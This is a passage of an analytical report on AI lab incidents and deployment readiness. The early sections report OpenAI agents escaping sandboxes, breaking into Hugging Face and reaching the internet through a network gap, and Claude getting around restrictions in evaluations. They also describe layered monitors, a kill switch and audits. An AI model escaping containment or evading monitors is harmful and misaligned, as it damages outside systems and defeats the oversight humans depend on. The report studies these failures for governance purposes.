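OpenAI had a similar gap. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the company had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for a cybersecurity test in July, in which its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had focused the monitors on the work it considered riskiest.

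On 7 August OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had written much of the original framework in December 2023 and now considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

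OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most urgent alerts and they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17% less for the work itself.

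An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. A model in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, after what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

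If this alert counted as one of the most urgent, the August rule required staff to stop the run within about 45 minutes of the escape. OpenAI had the monitors and a reviewer who was awake and looking, but it lacked clear roles. The crew of the John S. McCain had a similar problem. They knew that something was wrong with the steering but didn't know who had control of it.

In a statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but neither assumption covered what would happen between the alert and the moment the model was stopped.

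OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* whether the company would "slap a Band-Aid on this" or find the root cause. During the 11-day pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of the strengthened sandboxes and found several previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. One test uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This went further than a quick patch, although 11 days is a short time in which to rule out a deeper cause.

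### Safety cases and the 35-second halt

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The people who want to start a job must therefore show that it is safe enough, as NASA's rules required until the night before Challenger's launch. A safety case also records its assumptions, so when one turns out to be false, as happened in September, staff know which other work depends on it.

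In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody has seen before. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. It is harder to judge from outside whether these bodies would delay a valuable training run.

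In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to ensure that decisions to stop research jobs take effect. Each job has an identity number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the number is still authorised. OpenAI did not want the stop to depend on researchers' own code, which they change constantly. Once a person or a monitor withdraws authorisation, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if Control Room itself fails, every job is refused.

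Control Room might have made the automatic stop work in September, because a monitor can now send the instruction directly. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. If staff again spend two hours deciding whether to stop a run, the faster switch will save very little time. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

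The monitors now work in layers, so that the checks that need the most computing power run on only a small part of the traffic. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest, to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent work. An AI investigator can then examine the agent's whole history before the system alerts a person. The random sample is meant to catch new kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers do not recognise. One such action has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If there are 50, sampled independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 92%.

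OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the actual incident. Even a delay as long as September's would have left more than a day to stop them. However, OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the monitors had to find.

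### Testing without the internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. In October, after a wider search of its records, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged that these cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than those of July.

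When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, the tools stopped all of them. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew about those cases and could design the tools around them. A better test would use attempts the designers had never seen.

Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Testing offline protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. Customers will let the released model browse the web, and a model that sees only stored pages may behave differently or recognise a test more easily. Suspending tests on the live web is still reasonable, because website operators never agreed to take part. But Anthropic may now have to wait until after release to learn some of what it would have learned in testing, by closely monitoring how the model is used.

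### What an independent audit could check

Most of the evidence about these events comes from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the whole organisation as well as its models, with access to internal decision records and interviews with staff. They include internal deployment, because a model can do harm without ever being released. With that access, an auditor could test claims about staffing and safety culture:

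| What the company claims | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|
| Somebody always answers urgent alerts | Night rotas, and the response to an unannounced test alert |
| Staff can stop a training run | The time from alert to halt in past cases, and how managers treated anyone who stopped a run needlessly |
| Reviewers take warnings about training tasks seriously | A second review of a random sample of dismissed warnings |
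| Safety concerns reach the people who decide | Written objections, the replies to them, and confidential interviews |

Some of these checks need little data. If reviewers are wrong one time in ten, a sample of 30 dismissed warnings would usually reveal the problem, as would a test with 30 planted errors. Culture is harder to measure. Interviews matter because managers and staff can honestly disagree, as they did at NASA about schedule pressure before the Columbia accident.

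Outside reviewers can already find problems that a company has missed. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported gaps in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An auditor with a continuing role could return to check whether such fixes work.

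Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that auditors who depend on a developer's fees may go easy on it. Barkett and colleagues would go further, with evaluators who are funded elsewhere, don't need the developer's cooperation and can publish their findings. Such evaluators would be more independent, but without that cooperation they might never see the rotas and the dismissed warnings unless a law gave them access.

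Illinois has passed a law that requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CPO Magazine describes it as an audit of security safeguards, so it may not cover staffing or culture. In September 2026 OpenAI backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

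At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 15 models between annual audits, and findings about any one of them would soon be out of date. Annual audits suit matters that change more slowly, such as who can stop a run and whether people raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues propose adding automatic monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident. Even so, the first compulsory audits in Illinois will come well over a year after the pauses of 2026.

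### Were the companies unprepared, or does stopping work?

The pauses in 2026 can be read as evidence that developers ran their models before they were ready to, or that developers can stop when they need to, even when they lose a lot by doing so.

When OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff, one employee took it as a good sign that the company was willing to give up a popular tool that was speeding up its own work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for the decision and for its candour, but warned that a company that keeps patching individual failures without addressing their common cause is "sitting on a time bomb".

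The timing of each stop helps to decide between the readings. A company that stops because a planned check has failed was prepared, at least for that problem, unlike one that stops because its model has already got into somebody else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered missing safeguards when they already needed them. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed escapes, though early evidence about Astra's hacking ability also contributed to the August pause. Anthropic's restriction in October followed actions on real websites.

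Two other decisions look better. Anthropic froze its training environments in April because its reviewers were falling behind, months before it disclosed any break-in. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, before any customer had used it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described that decision as part of the normal course of business, as a working check should be. The decision also set OpenAI back fairly little, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

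OpenAI became better at stopping a run between July and September. In July, its agents broke into another company while the monitors were off. In September, a model that escaped asked a chatbot some questions and set off an alert within 15 minutes. But this escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its network controls, and staff still took more than two hours to end the run. These are only the incidents that the companies found and chose to publish, some after long delays that angered officials in Australia and Philadelphia.

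So the first reading fits the companies' preparation for most of 2026, and the second fits what they did once they knew of a problem. A stop lasting months while a rival catches up would be the harder test. Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing down and the whole industry doing so, and says the latter needs government and companies to coordinate. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and nobody knows whether the company would have continued it if repairs had taken until spring.

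## Whether to deploy before preparation is complete

When a developer pauses its research, the delay mostly harms the company. But a hospital or an army that puts off using an AI system may leave patients or soldiers without help they could have had. An organisation can therefore have a good reason to start before it has finished preparing.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has turned this reason into a general rule. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk, but gave several orders based on this view:

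- New models: the department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is now a primary criterion when it chooses which models to buy.
- Waivers: a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring.
- Data: officials who refuse a data request from the chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.
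- Measures: the chief AI office tracks how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing and security approval now counted as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy has no specific measure of errors or accidents, although officials could include them under effects on missions. It is better on accountability, because each of its seven leading projects must have a single accountable leader.

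### Testing the case for speed

The case for launching early rests on four premises:

- Delay costs lives, security or advantage.
- Organisations learn by using a system.
- More preparation would remove little risk.
- People can undo the harm if something goes wrong.

In the strategy, Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous and that the military should learn through constant experiments in the field. He doesn't discuss how much risk preparation removes or which harms can be undone, although the answer to either question could reverse his conclusion.

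Delaying deployment gives up the benefits the system would have produced in the meantime, which are often smaller than those it produces later. At Penda Health, for example, AI Consult seems to have prevented fewer treatment errors in its first month than after clinicians had proper support. A clinic that skips this support to launch a month earlier gains only a month of the smaller benefit.

The harm from waiting is harder to judge when the reason for hurry is a rival. Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. An army that tests every model for three weeks stays three weeks behind an army that doesn't, but it does not fall further behind with each model as long as it finishes one test before the next model arrives. The gap could still grow if the faster army learned more from each model, so this argument depends on how well organisations learn from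 use.

Organisations that deploy before they are fully prepared can learn a great deal. Penda's staff had to watch clinicians work to discover that alerts were arriving late. But somebody has to record what goes wrong, and the reporting system at Veterans Affairs was not set up to do that for AI. High usage figures don't reveal mistakes in AI-written orders. Hegseth's demand for feedback within days is sensible, but the 30-day target means some of what people learn about one model will soon be out of date.

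An organisation can also learn from deployment without giving everyone access at once. A failure that occurs in one use out of 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 uses, so a small group can find it in a few days. Finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses with the same confidence takes about 300,000 uses. This is a reason to expand after fixing the common failures, because otherwise the larger group would be exposed to them too.

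Some preparation steps reduce risk much more than others. The repeated safety forms at English hospital trusts probably removed little risk, whereas a quick second check at Knight Capital could have prevented the whole loss. The Barrier Removal Board could usefully abolish duplicate forms, but the strategy lists both testing and slow contracting as blockers and gives the board no guidance on distinguishing useful checks from useless ones.

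How easily harm can be undone varies just as much. A company can reverse a wrong refund, but it can't recall a customer's medical history once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Hegseth's strategy applies the same approach to GenAI.mil and to Agent Network, a project to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The argument for speed is much stronger for GenAI.mil, where many mistakes are errors in a draft.

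### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 2007 the US military began sending thousands of armoured vehicles to war before it had finished testing them. The vehicles, called MRAPs (mine-resistant, ambush-protected), sit high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that directs bomb blasts away from the crew. Roadside bombs and similar devices caused about 75% of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, so each month without better vehicles meant more casualties.

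Marine commanders urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) in February 2005. The Marine Corps decided to send Humvees with extra armour instead, and placed its first MRAP orders in November 2006, 21 months after the request. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), GAO testimony to Congress, attributes the programme's subsequent speed to using only proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum and buying from several makers at once. Monthly production rose from 10 vehicles in February 2007 to more than 1,000 by the end of the year, and the military had 13,848 MRAPs in Iraq and Afghanistan by July 2009.

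The programme tested the vehicles while factories were already producing them. The Marine Corps first bought four vehicles from each maker and, from March 2007, checked whether they protected the crew and how they drove. It ordered thousands before troops had tried the vehicles in simulated missions, and thousands more before those trials ended. According to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), 110 vehicles from two makers failed to meet requirements and never went to the troops. That was less than 1% of the 14,173 on order, which was a small waste given the months saved.

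Training and repair suffered more from the hurry. MRAPs tip over easily because they are tall. Designers knew this from the start, and the military accepted the risk so it could get the vehicles to Iraq quickly, as Miles (2008) reports in *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*. By late July 2008, MRAPs had been in 78 accidents, of which five were fatal and 43 involved a rollover.

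In one of the fatal accidents, a driver turned too sharply at 5 miles an hour beside a canal. The road's edge gave way, the vehicle rolled into the water and two soldiers drowned. A month later the Army recommended that crews practise what to do in a rollover. CBS News' *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks* explains that power steering and quick acceleration could make drivers feel as if they were driving a bigger Humvee. Pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem with an aircraft that felt familiar.

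Drivers got hands-on training, and the programme had trained more than 22,000 people by February 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009). Rollovers fell from ten in April 2008 to three in June, even as the number of vehicles grew. More training may have helped, but so may the end of the spring rain, which softens the edges of roads.

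Buying from five makers sped up production but left mechanics with five sets of parts and procedures. In July 2008, when about 6,600 vehicles were in use, a centre to train mechanics on several makers' designs was still in its early stages. Nobody had yet worked out what the fleet would cost to run over a 15-year service life.

The number of lives the vehicles saved is disputed. Tadjdeh reports in *The MRAP* that the Pentagon's programme office put it at 40,000, which is hard to believe. In the one theatre of war that Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) studied in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, the Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month. At that rate, 40,000 deaths would take 98 years. The claim covers both wars and all the services, and more troops would have died without MRAPs, but these differences are unlikely to explain such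 a large gap.

Rohlfs and Sullivan compared deaths in Army units as the units' vehicles changed. They found that replacing medium-armoured vehicles, which cost about $170,000 each, with the heaviest type, which cost about $600,000 each, did not appreciably reduce deaths. They had to disguise the vehicles' names before publication, but both sides of the later debate treat the heaviest type as the MRAP.

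*Tell-Tale MRAPS* (Lamb, 2017) defends the vehicles with a different figure: by 2008, 6% of troops in MRAPs were killed or injured, compared with 22% in armoured Humvees. But Rohlfs and Sullivan replied to another critic that they had measured a unit's total casualties, not its casualties per attack. The two can differ if, for example, crews in safer vehicles take more dangerous roads.

MRAPs probably saved lives when bombs were frequent, though far fewer than 40,000. Rohlfs and Sullivan note that the heaviest vehicles arrived in a relatively safe period, and find suggestive evidence that they would have been worth their price in a more violent one. If so, the delay may have wasted much of their value. This supports the case for speed, but most of the delay came from officials deciding whether to buy the vehicles. Testing began about a month after the first deliveries, so cutting the tests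 would have saved little of the roughly 33 months between the request and the first units being able to use MRAPs in operations.

The programme also shows that organisations can learn from using equipment. Troops found the first MRAPs clumsy off the road, so the military ordered a lighter, all-terrain version for Afghanistan and applied lessons from the earlier vehicles. GAO reported in 2010 that the new ones were arriving ahead of schedule, with no major problems in testing or early use.

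AI differs from these vehicles in ways that affect the decision. Factories needed most of a year to reach full production, so the early vehicles could reveal faults before most crews had one, whereas GenAI.mil gained more than a million users in under two months. The MRAP's makers also used technology that engineers already understood, and the military knew exactly which danger it wanted to reduce, but neither is true of a general-purpose model that three million people may use for anything.

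### Early access for defenders

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. It moved quickly to give defenders access because it expected other companies to build similar models soon, and attackers could then use them to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so the company withheld it from the public.

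After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its entry requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

But early discovery helps only if somebody fixes the flaw, and open-source maintainers soon had a backlog. By 22 May they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies that scanned their own code with a separate Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

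The published counts of fixes also leave out much of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger. The low count of open-source fixes therefore isn't enough to judge whether early access was worthwhile overall.

Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them can add to the danger. Researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, and Anthropic follows this practice. If a volunteer maintainer has more reports than anyone could fix in 90 days, attackers may learn from publication about a flaw that is still open. Early access was therefore a good decision for organisations with engineers ready to make repairs, but it brought both benefits and risks for maintainers without them.

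### A rule for deciding

An organisation can compare the two sides with a simple rule. It should wait if:

(risk now − risk after preparation) × harm > weeks of delay × benefit per week

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to answer patients' questions at night. A serious failure would cancel the benefit of 200 ordinary weeks of use, or almost four years. The chance of such a failure is 5% if the hospital launches today. Six weeks of training and testing would reduce it to 1%. In an emergency, such as an epidemic that fills the telephone lines, each week of use would bring twice the ordinary benefit.

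| | Ordinary weeks | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided by waiting | 4% × 200 = 8 | 4% × 200 = 8 |
| Benefit lost by waiting | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Better choice | Wait | Deploy |

Under the same rule, waiting in ordinary weeks is worthwhile only if preparation takes less than eight weeks. Even if it takes only six, the hospital should launch at once if the system is worth more than about 1.3 units a week.

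This calculation has three difficulties. The first is that the probabilities are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. If the risk today is 3% instead of 5%, waiting avoids only 4 units of harm and the hospital should launch. Nobody launches the same system often enough to tell a 3% risk from a 5% one, so a manager who wants to go ahead can sincerely choose the lower figure. It is more useful to work out what level of risk would change the decision. In the emergency, waiting is better only if the risk today is above 7%, and people with no stake in the launch can discuss whether that is plausible.

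Irreversible harm is another difficulty, because the rule treats a permanent loss as equal to some large number of weeks of delay. A hospital that waits can still launch later, but it can't undo a leak of patient records. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before launching a system that could do permanent harm. But waiting can also do permanent harm, as it did to soldiers who died in Humvees while officials debated. Irreversibility favours waiting only when the worst results of a launch are more permanent than the worst results of delay.

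The rule can also fail if whoever applies it leaves out harm to others. If patients would bear 150 of the 200 units of harm and the hospital counts only its own 50, waiting appears to avoid just 2 units, so the hospital launches too early. A safety office may make the reverse mistake if its staff are blamed for accidents but never for delays, because they then have a reason to wait however useful the system is. When Marine officials downgraded the 2005 request for MRAPs, the danger of waiting fell on other people, who had to drive along the bombed roads.

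### Launching part of the system

An organisation can usually launch part of a system before preparation is complete. Suppose half of the hospital system's weekly benefit comes from questions about opening hours and appointments, and these account for a tenth of the added risk. Launching that half now gains 3 units of benefit over the six weeks and adds 0.8 units of expected harm, which leaves the hospital 2.2 units better off than if it waited. A full launch would leave it 2 units worse off than waiting. Even in the emergency, the partial launch is better, with a net gain of 5.2 units compared with 4 for a full launch.

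A partial launch works only if the organisation can separate the useful tasks from the dangerous ones. If half the benefit brings half the risk, waiting is better in ordinary weeks and a full launch is better in the emergency. The hospital also needs a technical limit on what the system may answer, because patients will ask about their medicines even if the project plan doesn't allow it.

A staged release limits the harm further by adding users gradually. The hospital might start with one clinic and have staff read every answer the next morning. Finding no serious errors in 300 answers would suggest that the true rate is below about 1%, which may be good enough for questions about parking but not chest pain. Each expansion should depend on such a result and not on a date. If the dates are fixed, each stage brings a new deadline, and the hospital may expand while its staff are still investigating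 the last error.

Before the first patient uses the system, staff should switch it off for an evening and answer the calls themselves, to test whether rollback works and whether enough people are on duty to take over. Rollback stops further harm but cannot undo harm already done, so it justifies an early launch only where staff would notice a problem quickly. Being able to switch the system off in a minute offers little protection if nobody reads its answers for a month.

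### How a readiness review works

A readiness review is a formal check before launch by people who have the authority to delay it. The US Energy Department has a detailed procedure for starting or restarting nuclear facilities. Its well-known order 425.1D is no longer current. The department replaced it with 425.1E in September 2024 and with 425.1F on 5 August 2026, although an older version continues to bind a contractor whose contract includes it. Under the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), a review goes as follows:

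1. The contractor that runs the facility notifies the department, normally at least 90 days before the review, and submits a plan.
2. The plan covers a list of core requirements, including procedures, training, maintenance and emergency drills. The contractor must justify in writing anything it leaves out. Officials normally decide within 30 days whether to approve the plan.
3. The contractor finishes the work that the plan requires before the review, such as training staff and testing systems together. If something is missing, it needs approval for a temporary safeguard.
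4. The department chooses a team leader who has no direct responsibility for the facility, and the leader picks qualified members who have none either, as far as possible.
5. The team normally spends a week reading documents, a week on site and a week writing its report. On site, it interviews staff and watches them demonstrate their work.
6. The team sorts the problems it finds. The contractor must fix "pre-start" findings before it begins, and needs an approved plan for fixing "post-start" findings later. Members who disagree with the report can add a minority opinion.
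7. A named official approves the start in writing. For a new reactor, that is the energy secretary or someone the secretary has appointed.
8. Where a start-up plan applies, operations then expand in steps, with extra oversight while the staff, equipment and procedures prove themselves.

The reviewers check for enough qualified people, procedures that define everyone's role and somebody to maintain the equipment, which are much the same conditions that an AI system needs. They judge what staff know from examination results, interviews and direct observation.

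A hospital could do a small version of this review for its night-time system in three days. Reviewers from another department would read the procedures on the first day. That night they would plant a wrong answer about a dose and see whether the staff on duty caught it and stopped the system. On the third day they would sort their findings into problems the hospital had to fix before launch, such as having nobody on duty at weekends to handle urgent questions, and problems it could fix afterwards, such as an out-of-date page in the training guide.

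The nuclear procedure would be much too slow to repeat for every new AI model. The order requires another review after a major modification, and a new model could easily count as one. A full review suits the first launch and large changes in what the system is allowed to do, while a shorter retest is enough for each new model.

Even the nuclear rules have become narrower. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) covered three hazard categories, but the current order covers only the two most dangerous. An independent safety board raised concerns in December 2023 about planned changes to Order 425.1D, according to a reply from the Department of Energy (2024). The American Nuclear Society reports in *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* that the government has since told the department to approve advanced reactors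 much faster and has set a target of having pilot reactors running by 4 July 2026.

Dropping the least dangerous category may be sensible, because it leaves reviewers more time for the others. A greater weakness is that the contractor sometimes reviews itself. After a major modification, for example, the contractor's own team does the review, and a senior contractor official normally approves the restart. Team members still cannot assess work they are directly responsible for, but they work for the same company as the people who want to restart.

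### Minimum practices for federal AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) set rules for AI in civilian agencies with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB wants agencies to adopt AI quickly without harming the public. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. According to the definition quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

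Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, watch for harm, train the people who use it and make sure it can fail safely. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal, and users must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

An agency can waive a practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". It must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Hegseth's strategy sets no such test for the Barrier Removal Board and doesn't require it to publish its reasons. The strategy does require officials to justify refusing to share data, so people who want to slow a project down have to prove their case, much as Thiokol's engineers did the night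 before Challenger's launch.

The nuclear order and M-25-21 differ most in who decides whether the rules apply:

| | Nuclear start-up order | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | At listed events, such as a first start-up or a restart after a safety shutdown | When an agency classes a use of AI as high-impact |
| How people check | A team reads documents, interviews staff and watches them work | The agency tests the system, assesses its effects and arranges an independent review |
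| What happens to gaps | The contractor fixes pre-start findings before it begins | The agency fixes them, obtains a waiver or stops the use |

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after the deadline. The Labor Department said it had put every required practice in place for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one use, but its published list gave no appeal process for the two it kept.

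Other agencies had complied less fully. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own list showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not finished an independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and similar rules had existed since March 2024.

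Agencies exempted some uses from the requirements by relabelling them. The Energy Department changed two Microsoft Copilot products at its Oak Ridge laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for decisions about people's rights. But the Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and clinicians at Veterans Affairs used general chat tools for patient notes without the high-impact label.

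Agencies hardly used the waivers. The one FedScoop describes was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department did not even class as high-impact. When relabelling a system removes every requirement at once, an agency has little reason to apply for a waiver it must justify publicly. Publishing the reason for each relabelling would close much of this loophole.

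The deadline still led agencies to withdraw several uses, and the public lists let outsiders see where NASA's statement differed from its records. The lists cannot show whether the completed practices made any system safer, because an agency can fill in the entry for training without measuring whether anyone catches more errors.

### When a review is empty

A review is useful only if its findings can change the launch. Even competent reviewers can report too late for that, as Gartner did when it gave its advice on Phoenix only two weeks before the launch. Reviewers need to finish early enough for people to fix the problems they find, and the organisation must be able to postpone the launch.

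Reviewers can also lack the relevant facts, as NASA's did before the Challenger launch. The nuclear order reduces this risk by sending reviewers to watch people work and by letting a member of the team record a disagreement. If an organisation reviews an AI system only through documents written by its project team, it will mostly learn what the project team already believes.

Temporary safeguards can also make a review ineffective. A hospital that has not trained its night staff might promise that a manager will check the system's answers until the training is complete. This is reasonable for two weeks if the manager has the time. Without an end date, the arrangement can become permanent, and the manager may gradually stop checking. The approval should therefore specify who does the extra work, when it ends and what happens if the preparation is still incomplete by then.

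An organisation can use its record of past reviews to check whether they have any effect. If one launch in five has a serious gap, competent reviewers would find nothing in ten launches in a row only about one time in nine. An organisation whose last ten reviews all approved the launch without changes may have prepared unusually well, but it should have an outsider repeat one of those reviews before it relies on the next.
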